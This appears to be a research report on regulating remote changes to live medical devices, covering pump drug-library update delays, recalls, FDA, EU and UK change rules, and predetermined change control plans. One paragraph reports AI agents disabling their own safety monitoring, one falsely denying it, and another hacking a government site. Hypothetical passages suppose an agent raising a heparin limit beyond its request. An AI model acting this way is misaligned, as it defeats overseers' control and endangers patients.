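Taken alone, these recalls would support changing live devices as little as possible, but the evidence on slow drug library updates, largely from one group of researchers, counts against that approach.

DeLaurentis, Hsu and Bitan (2018), in *Prevalence of wireless smart-pump drug library update delays*, used two years of pump alerts from 12 health systems in a shared database called REMEDI. Each alert includes the version of the drug library that triggered it. The researchers measured each delay from when a hospital replaced a version to the last alert from the old version. Eleven of the 12 systems had delays, with medians ranging from 22 to 192 days. The longest single delay was 661 days.

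Those numbers measure something different from Parkview's figure, which is that three-quarters of pumps update within 72 hours, so the two don't necessarily conflict. One pump forgotten in a storeroom and then brought back into use can set the figure for a whole health system, so a delay of 661 days doesn't mean that a whole fleet ran on old limits for nearly two years. The method can also understate the problem, because it misses pumps that had an old library but never triggered an alert.

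Earlier work had found widespread update delays on one major vendor's wireless pumps, according to Purdue University's *Yih group article published in J of Patient Safety*. A follow-up, *Unintended Patient Safety Risks Due to Wireless Smart Infusion Pump Library Update*, examined the effects of those delays at three hospitals. It is more useful for judging risk because it counted infusions rather than pumps that were late to update. At each hospital, nurses programmed at least 16% of all infusions on pumps with an outdated library. The researchers put false alerts at 18%, 24.4% and 27% in the three hospitals, apparently meaning warnings that the current limits would not have given.

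The researchers also found the two missed alerts, for propofol and potassium chloride. Neither case harmed the patient, according to a summary by AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality. The researchers measured needless warnings in large numbers, and such warnings give nurses less reason to trust the next one.

In the invented hospital group, a 16% share means that 16 of the 100 pumps running heparin would be using the old limit. If the new library corrected a dangerous error, the nurses using those 16 pumps would probably assume that their pumps had the correction.

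The delays come partly from the gap between when a pump receives a library and when it installs it, which *Tracking the Progress of Wireless Infusion Pump Drug Library Updates* (2019) describes on Alaris pumps. *Stakeholder perceptions of smart infusion pumps and drug library updates* reports a survey at five health systems in Indianapolis, in which only 18% of respondents knew that a pump that is switched on may not have the latest library. Fewer than 10% could identify the steps of the update process, though 53.3% agreed that it was effective. The researchers blamed the two-step process and the pump's display more than the staff, because the current version is hard to find and it is unclear when an update is waiting.

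Old device software can cause harm, as old libraries can. In December 2023 Smiths Medical asked hospitals to confirm that their Medfusion 4000 syringe pumps had the newest software version. According to ONS Voice, the news site of the Oncology Nursing Society, some faults in earlier versions could repeat a loading dose (a larger first dose), and others could interrupt one partway through. The FDA placed the recall in its most serious class. It covered 50,743 pumps sold in the US since 2010, with one reported injury and no deaths.

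However, one of the Medfusion faults, a wrongly displayed lower limit from the drug library, affected only versions 1.6.0 and 1.6.1, so an update seems to have introduced it. Installing every version promptly would have removed the older faults sooner but also exposed a hospital to this one earlier.

Tandem's 224 injuries and the single Medfusion injury don't show that changing devices is more dangerous than leaving them alone, because harm from a missed update is harder to recognize. A person whose insulin pump shuts down after an app update can easily connect the two events, but when a pump gives a wrong dose because it didn't receive last month's drug library, the patient and nurse have no obvious way to know.

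### No public case of an AI agent changing a live device

A limited search of news coverage found no public case of an AI agent reconfiguring a live medical device. That fits the view of the panel convened by Mamdani and colleagues, which in 2026 still called such uses of AI in smart pumps theoretical. But a case could have gone unrecorded. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors only in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). *Bots in charge* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey in which 72% of health industry leaders said that people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. The survey comes from Imprivata, which sells software for controlling access to hospital systems, and most of those tools probably have nothing to do with pumps.

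Elsewhere, agents with operational access have gone beyond what people asked of them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that one agent then falsely denied doing so, and that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation yet. KFF's *What Should Health Care Do About AI’s Lack of Guardrails?* (2026) describes another OpenAI agent that hacked into an Australian government website containing health care data. In the heparin example, the agent would make a comparable error if it took a request to cut needless alerts as permission to raise the limit.

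### Why the recalls give no failure rate

The people who made the changes that went wrong were authorized to make them, and no attacker was involved. Often the software or setting they changed was sound in itself but failed in combination with something else, such as a correct library on a particular version of the pump's software, or a workable network setting with a wireless module that couldn't handle it. Even a careful review of the change alone would have caught few of these faults, while testing it on the equipment in use would have had a better chance of finding them. The permanent fix was usually another release, which often took months to arrive.

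This evidence doesn't show how often remote changes go wrong. A recall record counts the devices that could have a fault but omits successful updates. Giuliano and colleagues report that Parkview moved from quarterly library updates to one every other month after it linked its pumps to electronic records. With 3,500 pumps, that is about 21,000 installations a year in one hospital group. If one in 10,000 failed, staff there would see about two failures a year, and people outside would probably never hear of them. The pacemaker notice gives rates, but they describe earlier updates done with a clinician present and can't be applied to a pump that updates itself in a corridor.

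The small number of recalls over wrong dose limits isn't reassuring either, because a limit that is too high is easier to miss than a blank screen and so less likely to be reported. The FDA also opens a recall record only when a company corrects or removes a product. A hospital that sets the wrong heparin limit in a drug library it wrote itself has done neither, so the error would not normally appear in the recall database, whether a pharmacist or an AI agent made it.

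## Which changes need the regulator's permission first?

No regulator reviews a hospital's heparin limit before its infusion pumps start using it. The FDA, the EU's notified bodies and their British counterparts review changes that manufacturers make to a device's design or intended use, and a new value in a drug library usually changes neither. Whether a change needs permission depends on the approved range, meaning the settings and behaviours that the device's marketing authorisation and supporting tests cover. A hospital can normally choose any value within that range, but a manufacturer that wants to widen it may need permission first.

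### The US test

In the United States, the manufacturer first decides whether a change needs the FDA's permission. Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), it must file a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in intended use. It may not sell the changed device until the FDA clears it. If the manufacturer concludes that a change falls below this threshold, it records its reasons, keeps the analysis on file and goes ahead without needing outside review. FDA inspectors can ask for the file later.

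The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how the agency wants companies to apply the test. The guidance isn't binding, but it is still current; the FDA listed it as final in June 2026.

Improvements can need permission just as risky changes can. The FDA says a company will probably need a new 510(k) if it changes a device in order to significantly improve clinical outcomes or to reduce a known risk, whatever the rest of the analysis shows. This delays some changes that would help patients. The argument for requiring permission anyway is that companies can be wrong about what will help, as Tandem was with its first fix for the battery-draining app.

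Pacemakers and most other Class III devices come under a stricter rule, 21 CFR 814.39. Their manufacturers must file a supplement to the original approval and wait for the FDA to approve it before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness. The rule omits the word "significantly", so smaller changes also need approval. Manufacturers list changes with no effect on safety or effectiveness in a periodic report. Under a narrow exception, a company can add a manufacturing check or make a label safer, such as by strengthening a warning, before the FDA approves the supplement if new information supports the change. The exception doesn't cover new dosing software.

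### The FDA's questions about a software change

For devices that need a 510(k), the guidance takes manufacturers through a flowchart. In simplified form, the questions are:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the software or the device? If so, the company probably doesn't need a new 510(k).
2. Does it only bring the device back to the specification that the FDA last cleared? Again, probably no submission.
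3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control? If so, the company probably needs a new 510(k).
4. Does it add or alter a safeguard that is necessary to prevent serious harm? Probably a new 510(k).
5. Could it significantly affect how the device performs its clinical job? Probably a new 510(k).

If a change passes all of these, the company must still check whether it is one of a few harder cases, such as a complete rewrite of a core algorithm. If it isn't, the company documents the change and proceeds. Serious harm here means death, permanent impairment or an injury that needs professional medical treatment. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a motor in a laboratory machine gets hot enough to cause a minor burn. Fixing the motor reduces a hazard but doesn't require a submission, because a minor burn isn't serious harm.

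Whether a repair restores the specification can depend on where the fault came from. The FDA describes two versions of nearly the same bug, in which a laboratory analyser merges new records with old ones. In one, programmers made a coding error, so the repair restores the cleared specification and the company only has to document it. In the other, someone worded the software requirement incorrectly, so the repair changes the specification and the company has to go on to the questions about risk. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer could usually roll back to the last cleared configuration without a submission, which helps because rollbacks are often urgent.

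The FDA's general principles make the test stricter than the list suggests. Software tends to fail in the same way whenever the same conditions arise, so companies often can't estimate the probability of harm. In that case, the FDA wants them to judge the risk by severity alone. If a company's own analysis shows that a change could significantly affect safety, it must file a submission even when every test goes well.

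The other principle is that a company has to compare each new version with the device the FDA last cleared, rather than with the previous version, so small changes can add up. Ten adjustments to an alarm might each be too minor to need a 510(k) on their own, but the tenth could still require one if the alarm by then differs enough from the cleared version.

### Choosing a setting and widening the range

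Two more of the FDA's examples show the difference between a new setting and a wider range. Both involve a surgical robot that stops moving if its position sensors disagree by more than a set threshold. False alarms interrupt the surgeon, so the manufacturer adjusts the thresholds. In one example, the robot still meets its original specification for how far the instrument tip may travel before it stops, so the question about safeguards doesn't trigger a new 510(k). In the other, the manufacturer also widens the specification, and its analysis finds the extra movement safe. The change still needs a new 510(k) because the cleared device relied on the narrower specification to prevent serious harm.

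The heparin proposal, like both of these changes, is meant to stop a safeguard from interrupting people needlessly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospital group's hard limit is 25 units per kilogram of body weight per hour, the AI agent proposes 30, and the manufacturer's software accepts any limit up to 40. Raising the limit to 30 uses the library software for what the FDA cleared it to do. The manufacturer has changed nothing, so it has nothing to submit, and the 510(k) rule doesn't apply to the hospital as a user. A limit of 45 would require someone to alter the software, and the manufacturer would then face the question about safeguards.

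The same distinction applies to implanted heart monitors. A clinician who changes a patient's detection settings through a website is using a function the FDA has already reviewed. But in another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer that adds a new programming mode to such a monitor needs a new 510(k), because the mode transfers energy into the patient's body in a way that could cause serious harm.

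A hospital that bypassed the pump's maximum itself, for instance by having an agent modify the software, would lose the protection of being an ordinary user. US rules classify anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance or safety specifications as a remanufacturer, who takes on many of a manufacturer's duties.

The approved range describes what the manufacturer has shown the device can do reliably, not which doses are safe. A pump may deliver fluid accurately at a rate that would kill a patient if the bag contained heparin, and the library software may accept a limit that no pharmacist would choose. Raising the limit from 25 to 39 in the example would be legally as simple as raising it from 25 to 26. Releasing the higher limit, a one-way decision, therefore needs no regulator's permission, while the FDA would expect a 510(k) for a change that has an occlusion alarm start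 indicating which side of the pump has the blockage.

### Changes to devices in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has a similar dividing line, but the review depends more on the device's class. For Class III devices and most Class IIb implants, the notified body certifies each device individually. The manufacturer needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. The notified body then decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or start a new assessment.

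For most other Class IIa and IIb devices, the notified body certifies the manufacturer's quality management system and checks the technical documents for a sample of its products. The manufacturer must report any planned substantial change to that system or to the range of devices it covers. Notified bodies must also have contracts and procedures for reviewing changes to approved designs and intended uses. The manufacturer should therefore report an important change to a pump's software to the notified body, although the contract may partly determine which small changes can go unreported.

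In the EU, hospital infusion pumps are usually in Class IIb, because delivering drugs can be hazardous. Closed-loop systems are in Class III if their own measurements largely determine the treatment. A device like the iLet, which the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route, would therefore face the strictest change rule in the EU but the middle one in the United States.

MDCG 2020-3, the main EU guidance on what counts as a significant change, covers older devices that manufacturers may keep selling for a time under certificates that predate the MDR, as long as they don't significantly change the design or intended purpose. A manufacturer that does make such a change loses the benefit of the old certificate and needs full certification under the MDR, not just approval of the change. Under the guidance, a changed algorithm is significant, as is a closed-loop algorithm that replaces user input,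 but bug fixes and security updates usually aren't. The guidance isn't binding for devices that already have an MDR certificate, but its categories are a reasonable indication of which changes a notified body will want to see.

Under the MDR, as in the US, a hospital counts as using the device when it sets a value that the manufacturer has provided for. If the hospital modifies the device in a way that may affect compliance, it can take on the manufacturer's obligations.

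### When the AI Act reaches medical devices

Devices that contain AI must also comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. The resulting duties include risk management, data quality and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the start date of these duties for medical devices to 2 August 2028.

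The postponement for medical devices is one year, because the original AI Act had already given AI in regulated products until August 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, counts from August 2026, the Act's general start date, which would make the delay two years.

From 2028, the AI Act will also require a new conformity assessment for any "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system goes on sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Changes to a learning system that the provider specified in advance don't count. For medical devices, the notified body will examine the AI requirements as part of the device assessment, so manufacturers should need only one procedure to cover both sets of requirements.

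The high-risk duties apply to AI systems already on the market before August 2028 only if their design changes significantly after that date. If one unit was sold before then, later units of the same type and model are exempt on the same terms, according to the European Union's text. According to the original Act, a significant change is essentially the same as a substantial modification.

This gives manufacturers a reason to leave old AI unchanged. A company that sells a bedside monitor in July 2028 could keep its alarm model for years without any high-risk duties, while releasing a better model in 2029 might trigger them all. Under the amendment, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. That deadline covers monitors for public hospitals only if the hospitals count as public authorities, which may well vary between countries.

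The content of the duties is also unsettled. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act requirements it will limit because laws such as the MDR already give equivalent protection. The European Parliament had wanted to move every product law on the Act's main list into a lighter category, but the final text moved only machinery. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) concludes that device manufacturers still face dual compliance. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) describes a still-pending December 2025 proposal to revise the MDR, which could change this by making the device rules the primary framework for AI in devices. A company designing an alarm model for release in late 2028 knows the date but can't yet be sure which requirements will apply in full.

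### The United Kingdom in 2026

Great Britain still applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which carry over the EU directives that the MDR replaced. (Northern Ireland follows the MDR.) Approved bodies fill the role that notified bodies have in the EU. A manufacturer must tell its approved body about substantial changes to its quality management system or product range. For a Class III device, it also needs further approval for design changes that could affect compliance with the essential safety requirements. A hospital does not need approval to edit a drug library.

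In May 2026, the MHRA (2026) published draft amending regulations, which Morgan Lewis calls the most significant overhaul of Great Britain's pre-market rules in years. The draft includes explicit cybersecurity obligations. According to Medilink South West's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026*, it would also let manufacturers define certain software changes in advance and make them without another assessment. Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* notes that the draft brings technical documentation much closer to the MDR's requirements. In May, Osborne Clarke expected the government to adopt the regulations in December 2026 and bring them into force in June 2027, with a three-year transition for existing general devices (*Products*, 2026).

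Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026) reports that Great Britain will go on accepting devices with the EU's CE mark indefinitely. This decision may matter more for a pump that is already in use. A manufacturer that relies on its CE mark will presumably keep taking design changes to its EU notified body and have little reason to use the new British route. Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform* describes another route in the draft regulations, which lets some devices authorised by trusted foreign regulators onto the British market. Both measures reduce duplicated work, but they also mean that a regulator or certifier abroad will often decide whether a change to a pump on a British ward needs review.

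Further reform will probably be aimed more directly at AI. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published in September, devotes a chapter to "proportionate lifecycle regulation", meaning oversight that continues after a device goes on sale and varies with its risk. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in October, according to Robinson's *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (2026). The MHRA is already testing the approach in its AI Airlock, a supervised trial scheme for AI devices, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). Amendments to a Health Bill would prepare for a new licensing regime for devices, according to Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026). None of this has yet altered who must approve a change.

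### Four changes under the three sets of rules

The table shows how the current rules apply to a hospital infusion pump or, for the alarm algorithm, a bedside monitor. The US entries are for a device that needed a 510(k), and the EU and British entries are for devices that needed outside assessment but are not in Class III.

| Change | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
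| Hospital raises the heparin limit from 25 to 30, inside the range | No submission | No approval | No approval |
| Manufacturer raises the maximum from 40 to 50, so that the hospital can set 45 | New 510(k) likely | Notified body review likely | Review likely, by an approved body or, for a CE-marked pump, the EU notified body |
| Manufacturer installs a new alarm algorithm | New 510(k) likely | Notified body review likely; from August 2028, possibly an AI Act assessment too | Review likely, as for the higher maximum |
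| Manufacturer issues a security patch with no other effect | No submission; document it | Usually no approval; document it | Usually no approval; document it |

The higher maximum is the less obvious of the two heparin cases. The manufacturer could argue that the pump works as before and that each hospital still chooses its own limit. But the old maximum stopped a pharmacist from typing 300 instead of 30, and the new one would allow a somewhat larger mistake. Whether the change crosses the US threshold depends largely on whether the maximum was a safeguard against overdose in the cleared device. If the manufacturer's risk file listed it as one, a 510(k) would be hard to avoid. If it was only an arbitrary data-field size, the case for a submission is weaker.

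New alarm algorithms are easier to classify. In one FDA example, a manufacturer changes the software that detects life-threatening heart rhythms in intensive care. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) because the change affects how many dangerous rhythms the monitor catches and how many false alarms it gives. Adding a "snooze" button to a low-risk alarm on a dialysis machine doesn't require one, because the conditions that set off the alarm stay the same. Replacing one AI model with another is probably closer to the heart rhythm case, even if the manufacturer makes the same performance claims for both. The FDA warns that completely rewriting a core algorithm may by itself require a submission, because it can affect performance indirectly.

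For the security patch, the answer depends on whether it has "no other effect". The FDA's examples include encrypting a device's configuration file and requiring a passcode from remote users, which would both be sensible protections for a pump that an AI agent can reach. If the company finds any side effect, it has to work through the remaining questions. But the company does the checking itself and can easily miss a side effect, as the CADD-Solis recall showed. For example, a patch that changed how a pump connects to the network could fail on a ward even if it had passed every test on the manufacturer's own equipment.

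Some of these answers would be different for Class III devices. The FDA approved the 2017 pacemaker firmware before release, even though it was a security patch. In the EU, a new dosing algorithm for a closed-loop insulin pump would need the notified body's approval if it could affect safety or performance at all.

### Where the rules fit badly

With few exceptions, these tests concern what changed and how much harm it could do, not whether a person or an AI system decided on it. A good argument for this is that a limit of 30 affects a patient the same way whether a pharmacist or an agent chose it. A rule that depended on who chose the limit would also be easy to evade, since a pharmacist could retype the agent's number.

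The argument is weaker for a long series of changes than for a single one. An agent can propose changes faster than people can review them, and several hospitals using the same agent may make the same mistake at once. Small steps are a particular problem because each one looks minor. If the agent raises the heparin limit by 5% nine times, the limit goes from 25 to about 39, which is still inside the approved range. A manufacturer making the same changes to its own software would have to compare the latest version with the one the FDA last cleared. A hospital has no equivalent duty, so it would need to keep its own fixed baseline to notice the drift.

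The US test also depends partly on intent, which is awkward when software proposes the change. The FDA expects a manufacturer to consider first whether it intends the change to significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A company could describe an AI-generated change to a device's alarm as routine optimisation without knowing why the AI proposed it. The later questions about risk might reveal a significant effect, but only if someone at the company understands the change well enough to answer them.

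In a few places, the rules take account of who or what makes a decision. In one FDA example, the operator of a laboratory analyser used to check for invalid sample numbers. The manufacturer automates the check, so the machine withholds the result itself. The manual check was adequate, but the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) because automating it alters a safeguard and a failure could lead to the wrong treatment. The closed-loop example in the EU guidance on older devices is similar.

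In both examples, a manufacturer builds automation into the device. If the pump company added an AI agent to its library software, it would have to consider whether the agent changed a safeguard or the intended use, especially since the FDA cleared LifeShield's library software for use by pharmacists. The FDA would then review the tool, probably once, rather than each limit it later proposed.

If the hospital group instead connected a general-purpose agent to the library software through a pharmacist's account, the pump company would have changed nothing and might not know about the agent. In the EU, the AI Act's high-risk rules for products might not apply either. They cover AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the hospital's agent may not be a component of the pump at all. If it is a component, the amended Act doesn't treat it as a safety component when it is used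 solely for convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health, as a wrong heparin limit clearly could.

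## Can a regulator approve an AI's future changes in advance?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve an AI device's future changes in advance if the manufacturer describes them precisely enough to test. AI models usually improve by retraining on new data, and a significant retraining ordinarily requires a new application to the FDA, called a marketing submission. In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the manufacturer lists future changes and the tests each must pass, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

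Congress gave predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which are optional, a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the US device statute. A change that is consistent with an authorised plan does not need a new 510(k) or, for a Class III device, a supplement to the approval. The FDA may require the company to meet set performance levels, update the labelling, and notify people if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

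### The three parts of a plan

The FDA explained what it wants from manufacturers of AI devices in non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The August 2025 reissue keeps the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the reissue includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios, as the 2024 text did.

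One of the hypothetical examples in the 2024 text is software for intensive care. It reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure from a bedside monitor, and sounds an alarm when its AI model detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms. Its plan would contain:

1. A description of modifications, which lists each planned change and the performance it must reach. Here the company will retrain the model on more data. False alarms must fall significantly, while sensitivity (the share of unstable episodes the model catches) stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.
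2. A modification protocol, which sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and update devices in use. It includes pass marks chosen beforehand.
3. An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, including effects on the rest of the device.

The FDA left the numbers out of its example but wants them in a real plan. If the original sensitivity were 90% and the margin 2 percentage points, the company could release a retrained model that misses up to 20 more episodes in every 1,000, in exchange for fewer false alarms. The company and the FDA would agree to this trade, which may be a good one, before the retrained model exists.

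The FDA asks companies to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original device. If each version only had to come within 2 percentage points of the last, five updates could take sensitivity from 90% to 80% without failing a test. Applying the same limit to the original device keeps sensitivity from falling below 88%. The statute similarly guards against drift between companies by requiring a rival that bases its own 510(k) on the device to compare its product with the version authorised before any changes under the plan.

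Ruling out such a small drop takes a lot of patients. If the company treats 90% as a known figure, it needs roughly 2,400 unstable episodes to have a 90% chance of showing, at the usual confidence level, that an equally good model stays above 88%. With a 5-point margin, it would need about 380. A tight margin protects patients better but can make the plan too expensive to use.

Companies can also retrain a model many times and test each version. Suppose a model that is just bad enough to fail has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 such models passes is about 40%. The FDA wants companies to keep test data out of model development, and asks how they will prevent bias if they use the same test data more than once. If a change fails its tests for a reason the company can't resolve, the protocol should commit the company to recording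 the failure and dropping the change.

### Two questions before each change

Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the company asks two questions about each change:

1. Does the description of modifications list it?
2. Did the company follow the protocol's methods and meet its performance requirements?

If the plan lists the change and the company followed the protocol, the company documents the change in its quality management system and goes ahead. If the plan doesn't list the change, the company applies the ordinary test for whether a change needs a new submission, and a minor change may not. If the plan lists the change but the company departed from the protocol, the company will probably need a new submission, because plans are meant only for changes that would otherwise require one.

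In the intensive care example, the company retrains the model, false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The company updates the labelling, informs users and releases the new model without a submission.

The FDA then describes a change that doesn't qualify. The company retrains the model and finds the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as before, but notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The company wants to add this to the device's indications. The plan includes no method for testing predictions, and the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so the company needs a new submission.

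This outcome depends on someone noticing the new ability. An alarm that sounds 20 minutes before a patient deteriorates may look false to a nurse, and a test could also count it as false, depending on how the protocol defines the start of an episode. The FDA doesn't discuss a model that meets the false alarm target and also gains this ability without the company realising.

A change listed in the plan can also require a new submission if the company doesn't follow the protocol's method. In another example, software recommends ventilator settings, which a healthcare provider then enters. The plan allows retraining for patients with a particular condition. The company retrains the model but has to use a different reference standard (the accepted answers against which it judges the model) from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new submission.

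If a company changes a device in a way that departs from its plan, the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, and could seek seizure or an injunction. The company is allowed not to use the plan at all.

### Automatic changes and local changes

A plan should state whether each change will be automatic or involve a person. The FDA also calls automatic changes "continuous learning". It will consider plans for such changes but regards them as more complex, and it suggests that companies limit how far automatic updates can go. *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (Paulsen, 2024) lists other points the agency would probably consider, including how specific the changes can be, how the company will monitor performance across sites, and how users will learn of automatic changes.

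The plan should also state whether every device will receive the same change or devices will differ between hospitals or patients. For local changes, the company has to explain which local conditions justify them. The ventilator example is local, since the company updates the software only at the sites concerned. The company uses the labelling to tell users how the new model accounts for local experience.

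Local changes are harder to test. A hospital with 40 unstable episodes a year would need 60 years to collect the 2,400 in the sensitivity calculation. A manufacturer adapting the alarm model to that hospital would have to accept a much wider margin or pool data from elsewhere, which weakens the evidence that the change suits local patients. Local versions also make faults harder to trace, because two hospitals with the same product may have different models.

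### Updating, monitoring and rolling back

The last part of the protocol covers the release. In an appendix, the FDA suggests that companies consider whether devices will update themselves when idle or staff will do it, and how the company will check alarms and other critical functions afterwards. It also asks whether users can read the new labelling first or opt out, and whether the software needs testing with the equipment it connects to. Such a test might have exposed the CADD-Solis pump's problem with new network settings.

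The monitoring questions cover how the company will track adverse events for different updates, detect changes in performance among patient subgroups, and respond if a new version does worse than earlier ones. The final question is whether the company will have criteria or a plan for rolling back an update, "if applicable", which is rather weak wording for one of the main protections against a bad release.

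None of the questions in the appendix cover staged release, so a company could answer them all while proposing to update every device at once. The FDA says the list isn't exhaustive, and a reviewer can ask for more, but the guidance doesn't set a normal expectation that companies start with a small number of devices.

### What a plan cannot cover

A PCCP can't change a device's intended use, and the FDA expects most changes to its indications to fall outside a plan too. In one example, a company retrains software that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes so that it also finds collapsed lungs. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but it still needs a new submission.

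The changes must also be specific and testable, and the FDA recommends including only a few. "Improve the algorithm as data become available" would be too vague. A company apparently can't use a plan to promise repairs to an inadequate device either, because Paulsen's summary of section 515C includes the condition that the device "remains safe and effective without any change".

Changes that need a major clinical trial are also unlikely to qualify. At the FDA's January 2025 webinar on the guidance, Aneesh Deoras, an assistant director at the agency, said that a change requiring the FDA's permission for a human study would probably be too significant for a PCCP.

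Each plan applies only to the version of the device that the FDA authorised with it. If the company later makes a significant change outside the plan, it must include the plan in the new submission to keep using it. Adding a plan to a device already on sale also requires a new submission. If the FDA and the company can't agree on a plan, the agency may authorise the device once the company withdraws the plan.

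In the heparin example, raising the hospital's limit from 25 to 30 doesn't belong in a PCCP because it needs no submission. Suppose the pump company builds an AI tool that recommends limits to pharmacists, and the FDA authorises it with a PCCP. Retraining the tool on newer alert logs could qualify. Allowing it to release limits itself almost certainly couldn't, because the tool would then be doing the pharmacist's job instead of advising the pharmacist. A general-purpose agent that the hospital connected on its own would have no PCCP unless someone had obtained FDA authorisation for it as a device.

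### How widely companies use PCCPs

The FDA wrote in December 2024 that most submissions with PCCPs it had reviewed were for devices using machine learning. Neither the guidance nor the webinar gives a total. Researchers can count them from public records, because the FDA's authorisation letter names the plan and its version, and the public summary should describe the planned changes and tests. Companies may leave trade secrets out of the summary, so a hospital may learn that a model will change but not every detail of how.

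The guidance identifies three types of change that may suit a plan: better performance from retraining, compatibility with new inputs or equipment, and use in a specific subgroup of the patients the device already covers. Interest extends beyond the United States, and Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) refers to the "burgeoning global adoption" of PCCPs.

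Automatic learning has advanced much less. According to Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, the FDA had approved no continuously learning device as of November 2024. FDA staff confirmed at the webinar two months later that companies could propose plans for such devices, which doesn't guarantee approval. Two detailed accounts of the FDA's 2026 discussion paper, one by Lenz and the other Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), mention no authorisation since then, though neither was meant to list them. The iLet insulin pump adapts doses to its user, but it isn't clearly an exception, because continuous learning in the FDA's sense means that software changes the AI model itself.

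Section 515C covers all devices, with or without AI. The FDA published draft guidance on PCCPs for all devices in August 2024, and its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the final version among the agency's top priorities for the year that ended in September 2026. The list shows what the agency intends to publish, and MedTech Dive reported that several other documents on it had carried over from the year before. The statute already lets pump companies submit plans before the guidance is final. In principle, a plan could include raising the pump's maximum heparin limit from 40 to 50.

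### Similar rules in other countries

The EU's AI Act has a shorter version of the same idea. It exempts changes that the provider of a learning system specified in advance, if the technical documentation describes them and shows how the system will continue to comply. The exemption applies only under the AI Act, so a notified body may still have to approve a new dosing algorithm under the Medical Device Regulation.

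Great Britain's draft regulations include a similar provision, and the MHRA had already agreed on principles for such plans. Citeline's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices* reports that the British, US and Canadian regulators issued the principles jointly. Under these principles, plans should be narrow in scope, based on risk and evidence, transparent, and maintained throughout the device's life.

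Canada accepts predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for machine learning devices, so manufacturers don't need a licence amendment for each planned change. Japan has had a similar scheme, IDATEN, since 2020. Japan's regulator confirms a plan, and the company later notifies it of a change instead of applying for approval. In the US, the FDA might not learn of a change to a 510(k) device until it inspects the company or receives the next submission, which should summarise the changes made under the plan.

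### When another company changes the model

A PCCP is based on the assumption that the manufacturer decides when the device's model changes. The manufacturer may not decide this if the device is built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that another company trains and often runs on its own servers. The FDA noted in 2024 that generative AI devices may often rely on models "meant to change rapidly and often", and may query models that aren't medical devices. The underlying model can affect what the device refuses to answer and how it presents its output, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

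Suppose the pump company's tool runs on such a model. On Monday it reads the heparin logs and recommends a limit of 30. The model's developer installs an update overnight, and on Tuesday the tool recommends 35 from the same logs, even though nobody at the pump company or the hospital has changed anything.

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such updates. Arnold & Porter report that the agency is considering controls ranging from documentation in the manufacturer's quality management system to FDA authorisation before the change. PCCPs are one possible mechanism. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* adds that the manufacturer would retest the changed device on the capabilities assessed before sale. Comments closed on 19 October. The FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers.

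Requiring the pump company only to document the change would be quick, but the new model could influence drug limits before anyone outside the company had looked at it. Requiring authorisation first would work only if the company could keep the old model running during the review. If the developer withdrew it before the review ended, the tool would have to stop.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) might be a workable compromise if the company can test the new model before the tool starts using it. If the developer updates the model without notice, the company can't run the tests in its protocol beforehand, and the change falls outside the plan. The company's contract with the developer is therefore as important as the plan. It needs to guarantee a fixed version of the model, notice of any replacement, and continued access to the old version in case the company has to roll back.

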